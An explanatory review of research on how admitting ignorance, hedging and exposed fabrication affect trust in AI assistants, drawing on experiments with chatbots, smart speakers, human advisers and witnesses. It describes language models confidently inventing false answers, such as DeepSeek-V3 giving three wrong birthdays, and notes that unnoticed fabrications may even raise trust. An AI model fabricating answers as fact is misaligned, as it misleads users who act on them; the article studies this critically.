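# Does admitting ignorance or being caught fabricating cost an AI assistant more trust?

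## What is being compared, and how trust is measured

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. When a question falls outside what the model has learned, the assistant may reply that it does not know, or it may invent an answer and present it as fact. Such an invented claim is a fabrication, which most researchers call a "hallucination" and some call a "confabulation".

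An AI assistant can lose some of its users' trust by admitting ignorance or by being caught fabricating. An admission of ignorance disappoints the user at once, while a fabrication may please the user and reduce trust only if the user discovers it. The evidence comes from experiments with human advisers, witnesses and job candidates, as well as robots and chatbots. Researchers have measured quite different things as trust, so their results are hard to compare directly.

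### One question and four replies

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

An assistant that lacks the date has four possible replies:

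| Reply | Example | What the user sees at once | What the user may learn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | "I don't know his birthday." | No date. The user has to look elsewhere or give up. | There is no false claim to discover. If the date was easy to find, the user may think less of the assistant. |
| Hedge | "Perhaps 10 September, but I'm not sure." | A date with a warning. | The date is right or wrong. The warning was fair in both cases. |
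| Lucky guess | "10 September", which happens to be right | A date. | A check confirms it, and the assistant gets credit for knowledge it did not have. |
| Fabrication | "10 September", which is wrong | The same date in the same tone. | Often nothing. If the user checks, the answer proves false. |

When reading an answer, the user cannot tell a lucky guess from a fabrication. Both are definitive answers, meaning they express no doubt, and the model produced both in the same way. How often a guess is right depends on the question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion article to the paper, puts the chance of guessing a birthday correctly at 1 in 365. A coin toss would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question.

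Hedged answers are harder to classify. OpenAI sorts replies to a question with one right answer into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, with no separate category for, say, a date given with doubt. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, uses the term "partial abstention" for replies that decline to answer and then offer a possible answer anyway. Unlike a full abstention, a hedge gives the user something to act on.

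Language models produce fluent false answers because they learn the form of a fact more easily than the fact itself. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. A birthday follows no such pattern, so if it appears in the text only once or never, the model fills the gap with a plausible date. Later training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this is partly because most tests of models give no credit for abstaining.

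### Trust and reliance

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on positive expectations of that party's ability and conduct. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) uses a definition of this kind from management research. Vulnerability is essential to the definition, so trust depends on what a person risks by believing the assistant. Believing it about the dose of a medicine takes more trust than believing it about a birthday for a pub quiz.

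Kim and colleagues divide trust into beliefs and intentions. Trusting beliefs are what a person thinks of the other party, mainly its competence (whether it has the skills for the job) and its integrity (whether it keeps to principles the person finds acceptable). Trusting intentions are what the person is prepared to risk based on those beliefs. In their first main experiment, 200 students played a manager hiring a tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter confronted the candidate with an accusation from her last job. The students then rated her competence and integrity, as a measure of beliefs, and reported whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, as a measure of intentions.

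Researchers have applied this division to AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants judged an AI fact-checking system on statements about its competence, its honesty, and whether they would feel comfortable acting on its information. People also seem to judge an AI's competence separately from its integrity. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports an analysis of an eleven-item scale of trust in AI, in which competence ratings formed a separate group. Respondents apparently did not distinguish integrity from benevolence, as ratings of the two correlated at 0.97 and the researchers merged them.

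Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or ignores an answer. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, follow established research in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. On this view, trust is a broad impression of the system, while reliance is a decision the user makes for each answer.

Trust and reliance often move together, but not always. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes interviews and think-aloud sessions with students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. Its explanation is that the students based their trust on how much they thought each source knew, while social considerations, which favoured AI, shaped their reliance. This qualitative evidence from one group of students cannot show how common the pattern is, but it does show that a user may keep consulting an assistant without thinking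 highly of it.

In an experiment with 500 people, Zhou and colleagues found that detailed information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation, compared with a generic disclaimer. It did not make participants more confident about when to rely on the model.

Reliance is also hard to observe, because a user who accepts an answer may already have believed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises this problem for studies that count agreement with an AI as reliance on it. To avoid it, researchers need to know what the user thought before the assistant replied, or to choose questions on which the user has no opinion.

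### Abstention is not a safety refusal

Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for cases where the assistant lacks the knowledge to answer, where it withholds information because the request appears harmful, and where nobody could answer the question. In discussions of trust, it is more useful to limit the term to declining for lack of knowledge, because a safety refusal can imply that the user asked for something improper, while an admission of ignorance reveals only the assistant's own shortcoming.

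Many studies use "refusal" both for declining on ethical grounds and for admitting ignorance. Of the refusals analysed in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 70% appealed to ethics, 23% offered no reason and only 1% cited the model's own inability. Users' reactions to such refusals are weak evidence of how they react to "I don't know". In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals from those due to technical limits or missing information. Pasch applied it to nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two replies.

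*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "refusals" throughout, but the study tested abstentions. The assistant declined ordinary questions on subjects such as health, law and geography. Some participants also saw a reason, either that the assistant had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The others saw only a statement that it could not answer.

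### Unnoticed, suspected and exposed fabrications

A fabrication can affect trust only through what the user makes of it, and three situations need separate treatment.

If the fabrication goes unnoticed, the user believes the false date. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) point out in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that errors look like any other output, so users have to do the checking. An unnoticed fabrication doesn't reduce the user's trust in the assistant and may even increase it, since the user counts it as a question answered.

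A user who suspects a fabrication has doubts but no proof. The doubts may come from the user's own knowledge or from asking again, because a model that lacks the knowledge often gives contradictory answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different birthdays. Comparing assistants can also raise doubts. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, they received three different expansions, all wrong, while a user of only one assistant would have seen a single confident reply.

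Suspicion alone can reduce trust, at least between people. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, 71 students rated the job candidate just before and just after the recruiter mentioned the accusation. Ratings of competence, integrity and willingness to hire fell sharply, even though the recruiter had no evidence and the candidate had not yet responded. An accusation from a former employer is a stronger reason for suspicion than a vague feeling that a date looks odd, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots.

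A fabrication is exposed when the user learns that the claim is false. Carson and colleagues give the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, though astronomers had taken such pictures in 2004, long before the telescope's launch. They also mention lawyers who submitted court filings full of fictitious AI-generated citations. Exposure may come long after the reply, when the user has already acted on it.

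Readers of any experiment that involves false answers therefore need to know whether the participants found out. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, participants rated every answer and the system as a whole before the debriefing, so they may have suspected that some answers were fabricated, but no one had confirmed it.

### How researchers measure the effect

Some measures concern a single reply. Nahar and colleagues asked "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?" after each reply, on a scale from 1 to 5. They used a similar scale for perceived accuracy, but only for true answers and fabrications, because an abstention contains no claim to rate. Researchers who compare an abstention directly with a fabrication are therefore often comparing satisfaction, which is not the same as trust. A user can welcome a definite answer while doubting that it is right.

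Other measures concern the system as a whole. At the end of the session, participants in the same study rated how well twelve adjectives described the assistant, including "likable", "competent", "trustworthy" and "useful". They also rated whether they intended to use it in the future. The thirteen ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one score. The score is reliable, but it cannot distinguish a loss of trust in the assistant's competence from a loss of trust in its honesty.

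Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured trust with bets instead of questionnaires because what people report can differ from what they do. They showed participants 60 answers from a simulated AI system, each with a figure for the system's confidence. For each answer, participants decided whether the system was right, staked between 0 and 10 cents on that decision, and then saw the truth and their gain or loss. The researchers invented the questions because participants in an earlier version had looked up real ones to win more. A high stake shows that participants were confident in their own judgment of the system. Since they could stake the full 10 cents on the system being wrong, it indicates trust only if they also accepted the answer.

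The trust game also uses money, but unlike a bet on an answer, it measures whether people expect the AI to treat them fairly. In the version used by *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), participants received 100 points and could send any number of them to an AI. The number sent was tripled, and the AI then decided how many to return. Someone who expected little back might send nothing and still believe the AI's factual claims.

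Continued use is the measure closest to what developers care about, but researchers mostly have to settle for a substitute. The easiest substitute to collect is a user's stated intention to use the system again. A stronger test is to observe the user's next decision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment that compares the trust users report after one problem with whether they accept the AI's recommendation on the next. Researchers can then count both over-reliance, when the user accepts a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance, when the user rejects a correct one. A fall in reliance is not necessarily bad, since it may mean that users have stopped accepting wrong answers.

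Whether abstaining appears to hurt an assistant can depend on what is measured. Nahar and colleagues assigned 599 people to versions of an assistant that abstained on none, two or four of 18 questions. Abstentions without an explanation scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction, close to the bottom of the scale and below both true answers and fabrications. Yet the overall rating of the assistant did not differ significantly between the versions. Four abstentions in 18 questions is a modest number, and an assistant that declined half of the questions might have received a lower overall rating.

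## How people judge a source that says "I don't know"

People in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were unhappy when the assistant abstained, but they did not rate it significantly lower overall for doing so. The two judgments can differ because an admission of ignorance shows that the source lacks a fact, which may count against its competence. It also gives the listener some reason to think that the source knows the limits of its knowledge, which makes its other answers more believable.

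### What a listener can infer

How much an admission counts against a source depends on whether the source ought to know the answer. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows why:

P(expert | "I don't know") = P("I don't know" | expert) × P(expert) ÷ P("I don't know")

Admitting ignorance can lower or raise the probability that a source is an expert, depending on the question. Suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be an expert or a novice, and that novices admit ignorance half the time, whatever the question. An expert asked how many keys a piano has would hardly ever say "I don't know". If the chance is 2%, hearing that answer lowers the listener's estimate that the source is an expert from 50% to about 4%. An expert asked how many leaves are on all the trees in Yellowstone National Park would nearly always admit ignorance.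 If the chance is 98%, the same answer raises the estimate from 50% to about 66%.

These figures are illustrative, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them. Admitting ignorance lowers trust in a source when experts would admit it less often than novices, and raises trust when experts would admit it more often. The listener therefore needs some idea of what an expert would know. Most people have some idea of what doctors and piano teachers should know, but it is harder to say whether a good AI assistant should know a particular computer scientist's birthday.

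Even young children can judge whether a person's confidence fits what that person knows. In an experiment in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue to their credibility*, children chose between a person who had been confident and one who had been hesitant. From about the age of five, they were less likely to favour the confident person if she had lacked the information to justify it. Because the children had to pick one of the two, their choices may reflect distrust of unfounded confidence more than respect for hesitation.

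### Virtuous ignorance

Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015), in *The better part of not knowing*, use "virtuous ignorance" to mean admitting you don't know something because nobody could know it. They showed 16 questions to more than 100 children aged 5 to 10 and to 53 adults. Eight had answers that someone could find out, such as the number of keys on a piano. The other eight required impossible precision, such as the number of leaves in Yellowstone.

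For each question, participants saw two people who claimed to be experts. One gave an exact number, and the other replied, "I don't know because it is not possible to answer that question precisely." Participants then chose the better expert.

When the answer was knowable, every age group preferred the exact number, choosing it about 90% of the time overall. On the unknowable questions, adults chose the person who admitted ignorance 90% of the time. Children in their first two years of school did so 27% or 28% of the time. The figure rose to 47% in the second and third grades (average age about eight) and 74% in the fourth to sixth grades (average age about ten and a half).

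In a second experiment, 55 children and 40 adults first rated how hard it would be to find each answer. Even the five- and six-year-olds rated the unknowable questions as harder, yet they chose the person who admitted ignorance only 24% of the time, compared with about 83% for adults. Children's age predicted their choices, but their difficulty ratings did not. Kominsky and colleagues suggest that young children notice the difficulty but cannot yet weigh it against the appeal of a confident answer.

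The longer journal version, *The better part of not knowing* (2016), adds an experiment with questions about the future. Adults and children older than about nine again favoured the confident source for knowable information and the one that admitted ignorance for unknowable information.

These results support the view that people judge an admission of ignorance by what the source could reasonably know, but they are weaker evidence about how people judge a plain "I don't know". The person who admitted ignorance always gave a reason, and Kominsky and colleagues doubt that anyone would take a bare admission as a sign of expertise. The reason was the same for every question, and it made sense for the leaves in Yellowstone but was false for the keys on a piano. Participants who rejected the piano answer may therefore have been reacting to the false reason more than to the admission of ignorance.

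The fabricated answers were also unusually easy to spot. An exact count of the leaves in a national park is obviously made up, but an invented birthday looks just like a real one. Kominsky and colleagues acknowledge that adults, too, could be misled by a confident source if they did not realise that its precision was impossible. Adults' preference for virtuous ignorance therefore protects them only when they can recognise an unanswerable question.

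### When the source is a smart speaker

In *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with smart speakers, voice-operated devices that search the internet for answers. In each of 12 trials, 124 children aged 5 to 12 and 115 of their parents chose the better of two speakers. One speaker gave an exact answer, and the other said it did not know because a precise answer was impossible.

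The questions were of four types:

| Type | Example | Choices of the speaker that admitted ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Knowable number | How many keys are there on a piano? | Children chose it less than a quarter of the time. |
| Knowable fact about the present | What is the most popular household pet this year? | Children chose it less than a quarter of the time, but more often than for knowable numbers. |
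| Unknowable number | How many blades of grass sprouted in New York state last year? | Children chose it consistently only from about age 10. |
| Unknowable future | What will be the most popular boys' name in three years? | Most children chose it from about age 8. |

Adults treated the two types of unknowable question alike. Children accepted ignorance about the future at a younger age than ignorance about huge numbers, whereas earlier studies of human experts found the reverse. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues suggest that children expect a computer to be extremely good at calculation but no better than a person at foreseeing the future. If so, how much trust a source loses by admitting ignorance depends on what people think that kind of source can do, as well as on the question.

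Children who used voice assistants were more likely than other children to favour exact answers to unanswerable questions, particularly at older ages. The researchers speculate that these children had come to expect an answer because they had used the devices as calculators or for homework. The finding needs confirmation because its published estimates lie outside their own confidence intervals, which suggests a reporting error. The families were also unusually well educated, with 56% of the parents holding a graduate or professional degree.

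### Whether past ignorance counts against later claims

An assistant that says "I don't know" to one question will usually have to answer others, so it matters how much the admission lowers trust in those answers. Kushnir and Koenig (2017) studied this with three- and four-year-olds. Some watched a speaker who admitted not knowing the names of familiar objects, and others watched a speaker who named them wrongly. The children were willing to learn new things from the speaker who had admitted ignorance but not from the one who had been wrong.

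Each child in that study saw only one speaker. In *Preschoolers' Evaluations of Ignorant Agents are Situation-Specific*, Varhol, Kushnir and Koenig (2019) showed 41 preschoolers videos of two women. One looked at a ball, a cup and a shoe and said each time that she didn't know what it was called. The other only exchanged greetings, so the children learned nothing about her knowledge. The women then made competing claims about unfamiliar objects.

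The children now trusted her less because of her ignorance, but only on the subject where she had shown it. When learning what a new object was called, they turned to her or believed her in about 32% of trials. When learning what it was for, they did so about half the time, as expected by chance. They also shared stickers equally between the two women and were no less likely to pick her as the one who knew more.

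The damage was therefore narrow, even though it is extraordinary for an adult not to know the word "ball". When the children rejected the ignorant woman's name for an object, they were as likely to express uncertainty or make up a name as to accept the other woman's. Varhol and colleagues counted made-up names against the ignorant woman, along with expressions of uncertainty unless the child then said that both women could be right. So the 32% does not mean that the children chose the other woman's name in all the remaining trials.

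Users may not judge an AI assistant's ignorance as narrowly. A person who cannot name objects may still clearly know how to use them, but users have little basis for dividing an assistant's knowledge into subjects. If it doesn't know someone's birthday, they might see a gap in its knowledge of birthdays, of that person or of facts in general. Preschoolers' reactions to two women on video cannot show which conclusion users would draw.

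### Doubt about oneself and doubt about the event

A hedge falls between a definitive answer and an abstention, and its wording can convey either an adviser's lack of confidence or uncertainty in the advice itself. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice, forecast uncertain events, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

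*Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (Chicago Booth Review, 2020) gives examples of how advisers in the studies worded their predictions. In some of the studies, participants predicted the results of that day's sports games, with advice drawn from betting markets. A confident adviser might say that the Chicago Cubs would win. An unconfident one made the same prediction but began with "I am not sure, but I think". Other advisers expressed no doubt about themselves but described the outcome as uncertain. They gave the Cubs a 57% chance, called them "more likely" to win, or predicted a total score between 197 and 217 points for a basketball game.

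Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" lower on a set of qualities that included competence, credibility and trustworthiness. They did not penalise advisers who gave ranges or probabilities or called an outcome "more likely", and sometimes rated such advice above a prediction with no stated uncertainty. When they had to choose between two advisers, most preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty. However, they disliked "probably" when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

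Saying "I am not sure" did more harm than the logic of virtuous ignorance would predict, since no adviser can know the result of a game before it is played. A likely explanation is that the phrase draws attention to the adviser. An adviser who says "a 57% chance" seems to have studied the game and to know how uncertain it is, while one who says "I am not sure" leaves open whether a better adviser would have been surer.

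The finding helps an AI assistant only when it has a meaningful probability to report. A model with no information about someone's birthday could truthfully give each date a 1 in 365 chance, but that would be no more useful than abstaining. All the advisers in these studies made a usable forecast, so the results apply to hedged answers, not complete abstentions.

### Hedges in a medical search assistant

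*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges from an AI system. In September 2023, the researchers asked 404 people in the United States to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional search assistant based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Participants could also use the links in the answers or search the web themselves.

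The assistant was right on four questions and wrong on four. One group saw its answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). A fourth group had no AI answers. The results were as follows, with an asterisk marking a statistically significant difference from the group that saw no hedges:

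| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Trusting beliefs (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Trusting intentions (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |

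First-person hedges made participants less confident in the assistant's answers and less likely to agree with them, and improved participants' accuracy by about nine percentage points. The gain came from the questions the assistant got wrong, which participants answered correctly 33% of the time without hedges and 48% of the time with first-person hedges. People who saw no AI answers got 65% of those questions right, so the hedges removed only part of the harm from the false answers.

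The effect on trust depended on which part of trust the researchers measured. Participants who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the assistant, and one called it "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it". But their beliefs about its competence and integrity hardly changed.

Impersonal hedges had weaker effects on the group averages, none of them significant. This does not show that the two wordings work differently; when compared directly, they differed significantly only in trusting intentions, which were lower after first-person hedges. Impersonal hedges also clearly reduced agreement with the individual answers they introduced, from 85% for unhedged answers to 71% for hedged ones. In the first-person group, the drop from 80% to 73% was not significant.

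These figures may mean that an impersonal hedge casts doubt on a particular answer, while a first-person hedge casts some doubt on the assistant as a whole. Participants' explanations fit this reading. When asked why the assistant had expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed its limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

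The experiment probably understates how much good hedges can help. Kim, Liao and colleagues placed hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. In the impersonal group, hedging raised participants' accuracy from 33% to 48% when the assistant was wrong but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the assistant was right. A well-calibrated assistant would hedge mostly when it was wrong, which should increase the gain and reduce the loss. The assistant in the experiment was also wrong half of the time, and each person used it for only one session. People who use a better assistant for months might learn how reliable its hedges are.

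### How far the hedging results generalise

Stronger expressions of doubt can have much larger effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the gap between 4% and 52% is too large to dismiss.

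The 4% is far below the 73% agreement that Kim, Liao and colleagues found after first-person hedges, but their participants saw a full explanation with links after the hedge. A hedge before a detailed, sourced answer is a much weaker warning than one before a bare guess. The participants were also answering yes-or-no questions, on which people who saw no AI answers matched the assistant 58% of the time. "Maybe" also adds further doubt to "I'm not sure."

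The first person also seems to weaken expressions of certainty, at least between people, according to *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024). This fits the idea that first-person wording makes listeners consider the speaker as well as the fact.

A later experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), tested whether numerical scores could replace verbal hedges. It kept much of the earlier design. The 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with access to AI answers that were right half of the time. They saw uncertainty scores for the whole answer, for each step of its reasoning or for individual words, except for a comparison group that saw no scores.

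None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. Scores for the whole answer made participants less confident in their own final answers but did not increase their agreement with the AI. Scores for individual words made them agree with it more. Scores for each reasoning step led them to check less elsewhere, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. More detail about an assistant's uncertainty can therefore make people rely on it more.

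The experiment tested no first-person or impersonal phrases and had fewer than half as many participants as the earlier one, so it does not overturn the earlier result. But it is evidence against assuming that any signal of uncertainty will make users more careful. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guidance page for designers, recommends first-person hedges based on the 2024 experiment. It also warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and advises teams to test them with their own users.

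### When an admission is costly

Admitting ignorance reduces trust most when users believe that a competent assistant would have known the answer. Users come to expect answers as assistants get more questions right, so an "I don't know" that seemed reasonable from an early chatbot may look like a failure from a better one.

When an assistant says only "I don't know", users have to guess why, and they may decide it is incompetent. The assistant can give them another explanation by saying why the question is hard to answer. For example, an assistant asked for Kalai's birthday might reply that it found no public record of the date, which explains why even a well-informed source might not know it. But the reason has to be true. If the date is on Kalai's website, a user who finds it there will learn that the assistant searched badly or did not search at all.

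Some of the trust an assistant loses by saying "I don't know" has nothing to do with its competence, because the reply gives the user nothing to use. *The Quantity-Competence Presumption* describes children choosing between a speaker whose statements were true by definition, and so uninformative, and one who gave information they could not check. By age five, the children consistently preferred to learn from the informative speaker. Adults know more about the risks of unchecked information, but they come to an assistant for an answer.

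*Learning from AVA* (2026) reports mixed reactions in interviews with users of AVA, an AI assistant for policy and development research that says "I don't know" when it lacks evidence. One user called these replies very useful, and others took them as a cue to rephrase the question. Another said that if the replies kept coming, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Similarly, once the preschoolers in the study by Varhol and colleagues had someone else to ask, they became warier of a speaker who had admitted ignorance. Another AVA user wanted the assistant to do what an honest person would do and suggest where to find the answer.

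## What happens to trust when a confident answer proves false

An assistant that guesses instead of admitting ignorance is more persuasive if it sounds confident, but that confidence can make the loss of trust worse if the user later finds out that the answer is false. Most of the evidence comes from studies of human advisers and witnesses, but one experiment measured the effect with a simulated AI system.

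### Confidence as a commitment

Speakers can mislead others for their own benefit, so listeners need a reason to believe what they hear. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue that speakers can provide one by committing to a message, which means accepting a direct penalty or a loss of reputation if it proves unreliable. They see expressing confidence as a way of committing, which makes listeners more likely to accept the message but means the speaker loses more if it is wrong.

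Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, explain why speakers and listeners both benefit, on average, from expressions of certainty. Speakers with strong evidence can sound certain with little risk, and listeners are then more likely to believe them. Listeners can take certainty as a sign of strong evidence, because a speaker without such evidence would risk their reputation by sounding certain.

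Vullioud and colleagues derived three predictions from the account. The first was already well established, and they tested the other two in four experiments:

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence makes a message more persuasive. | Two people gave the same advice, one confidently and one not. | Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser. |
| A sender who won acceptance through confidence loses trust if the message fails. | Participants learned that the advice was bad. | They now trusted the unconfident adviser more than the confident one. |
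| The loss is smaller if people accepted the message for some other reason. | Participants chose between advisers who differed either in confidence or in competence, and then learned that the advice was bad. | Trust fell further for the confident adviser than for the competent one. |

Both advisers in the first comparison gave the same bad advice, so the difference in trust came from how they expressed it. The third result suggests that people's reasons for believing a source also matter. If people treat AI assistants the same way, an assistant they believe because of its record should lose less trust over a false answer than one they believe because it sounds sure.

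The account fits a language model less well than a person. People have a reputation to protect and can avoid saying "I'm certain" when their evidence is thin. A language model may state an invented birthday as firmly as a real one, so its tone is a poor guide to its accuracy. People's confidence can also mislead. According to *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, it can be reasonable to trust confident people who share your goals, but this leaves you vulnerable to people who fake confidence.

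### Witnesses who were certain and wrong

In two experiments using mock court cases, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had already found that a witness's confidence could backfire when the witness made an error. They reported the experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, and Jarrett (2007) summarises them for the British Psychological Society in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*.

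In the first experiment, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript about a theft on a university campus. The witness said he was either certain or not certain of his testimony. In half of the versions he also made a mistake, saying the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

Students found the witness more credible when he was certain, unless he made a mistake, in which case they found him more credible when he was uncertain. An uncertain prosecution witness who got the time wrong was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a certain witness who got everything right.

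In the second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. One was confident about everything. The other was equally confident about the accident and the weather, but less sure of their own activities earlier that day. Participants at first found the fully confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been right about the weather and wrong about their earlier activities.

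Accounts differ on how credible the two witnesses seemed after the error was revealed. Jarrett reports that the less confident witness became the more credible of the two. Lebensfeld (2022), whose master's thesis *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated* reviews these experiments, describes them as similarly credible. In both accounts, the confident witness lost more credibility for the same mistake.

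In a follow-up study, *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) found a clearer reversal. They also tested whether people simply prefer a modest witness after learning that both witnesses made a mistake. Lebensfeld explains that the researchers added a version in which the less confident witness was unsure about something true and sure about something false. MacCoun and colleagues concluded that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the ratings. People found witnesses credible when they were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched the accuracy of their testimony.

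Noticing whether someone's confidence matches their accuracy takes some effort. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment in which two witnesses were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other only when right. Adults later believed the second witness, unless something else was occupying their minds. Distracted adults relied on the consistently confident witness, as did children aged five and six. Users busy with other work may similarly fail to connect an assistant's earlier mistake with its confident tone.

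### Whether the speaker had good evidence

A confident mistake damages trust less if the speaker had good reason to be confident. Pozzi and Mazzarella tested this in two online experiments with 108 and 109 participants, using a car accident case adapted from the 2008 study. Two witnesses, one confident and one not, identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose which one to believe. They did this once at the start, again after learning whether the identification was correct, and a third time after learning how good the evidence for it had been.

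| What participants knew | Credibility of the confident witness | Credibility of the unconfident witness | Believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| The testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both had named the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| An identical twin explained the mistake | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| The testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
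| Both had named the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

In the first experiment, the confident witness recovered most of the lost credibility once participants knew about the twin. A small but statistically significant loss remained, whereas the 2008 study had found a full recovery. In the second experiment, the confident witness had been right, but participants rated him less credible when they learned he could not have seen the passenger's face.

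These results suggest that users may judge an AI assistant's false answers differently depending on their source. An assistant that repeats an error from a reputable reference work resembles the witness misled by a twin. An assistant that fabricates an answer lacks that excuse because it had no good evidence for its claim. Neither experiment included a witness who was both wrong and without good evidence, the closest match to an exposed fabrication. Since error and weak evidence each reduced trust in a confident witness, the combination would probably be very damaging.

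The second experiment is also relevant to lucky guesses. A user who learns that an assistant only guessed a birthday might trust it less, even though the date was right.

Weak evidence can reduce trust even when nobody knows whether the claim is true. Lebensfeld describes three earlier studies in which people learned that a witness had seen a crime under poor conditions, such as in bad light or from far away. This reduced belief in highly confident witnesses more than in moderately confident ones, until people believed both at similar rates. Lebensfeld then tested whether this happened because people saw the highly confident witnesses as poorly calibrated. The experiment found no support for that explanation, possibly because the information meant to change participants' view of the witness's calibration failed to do so.

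### Confidence in words and confidence in manner

People do not always punish misplaced confidence. In some earlier studies, group members who had seemed confident kept their status after others learned how badly they had performed. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, suspected that these members kept their status because they had shown confidence through posture and tone of voice, without making any claim that others could check.

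In their experiments, participants chose a partner for a game of guessing emotions from photographs, with a chance of winning money. One candidate was confident and the other cautious. Some participants read each candidate's statement about how well they had done in a practice round. Others saw the candidates talk about themselves, on video or in person, without mentioning the practice round. The confident candidate had an expansive or upright posture and a strong voice, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored equally poorly, or in the third experiment that both were average, and chose a partner again.

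| Experiment | How candidates expressed confidence | Chose the confident candidate before seeing the scores | Chose the confident candidate after seeing the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male candidates | Written statement | 68% | 40% |
| Male candidates | Manner on video | 69% | 67% |
| Female candidates | Written statement | 69% | 38% |
| Female candidates | Manner on video | 71% | 66% |
| Male candidates, laboratory | Written statement | 60% | 37% |
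| Male candidates, laboratory | Manner in person | 66% | 65% |

The confident candidate therefore lost the lead only after putting his confidence into words. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, since someone who only looked confident can still deny having expected a high score. In a further experiment, both candidates denied having expected one. Participants rated the believability of the confident candidate's denial at an average of 3.63 out of 6 when he had shown confidence only through his manner, but 2.33 when he had put it in writing.

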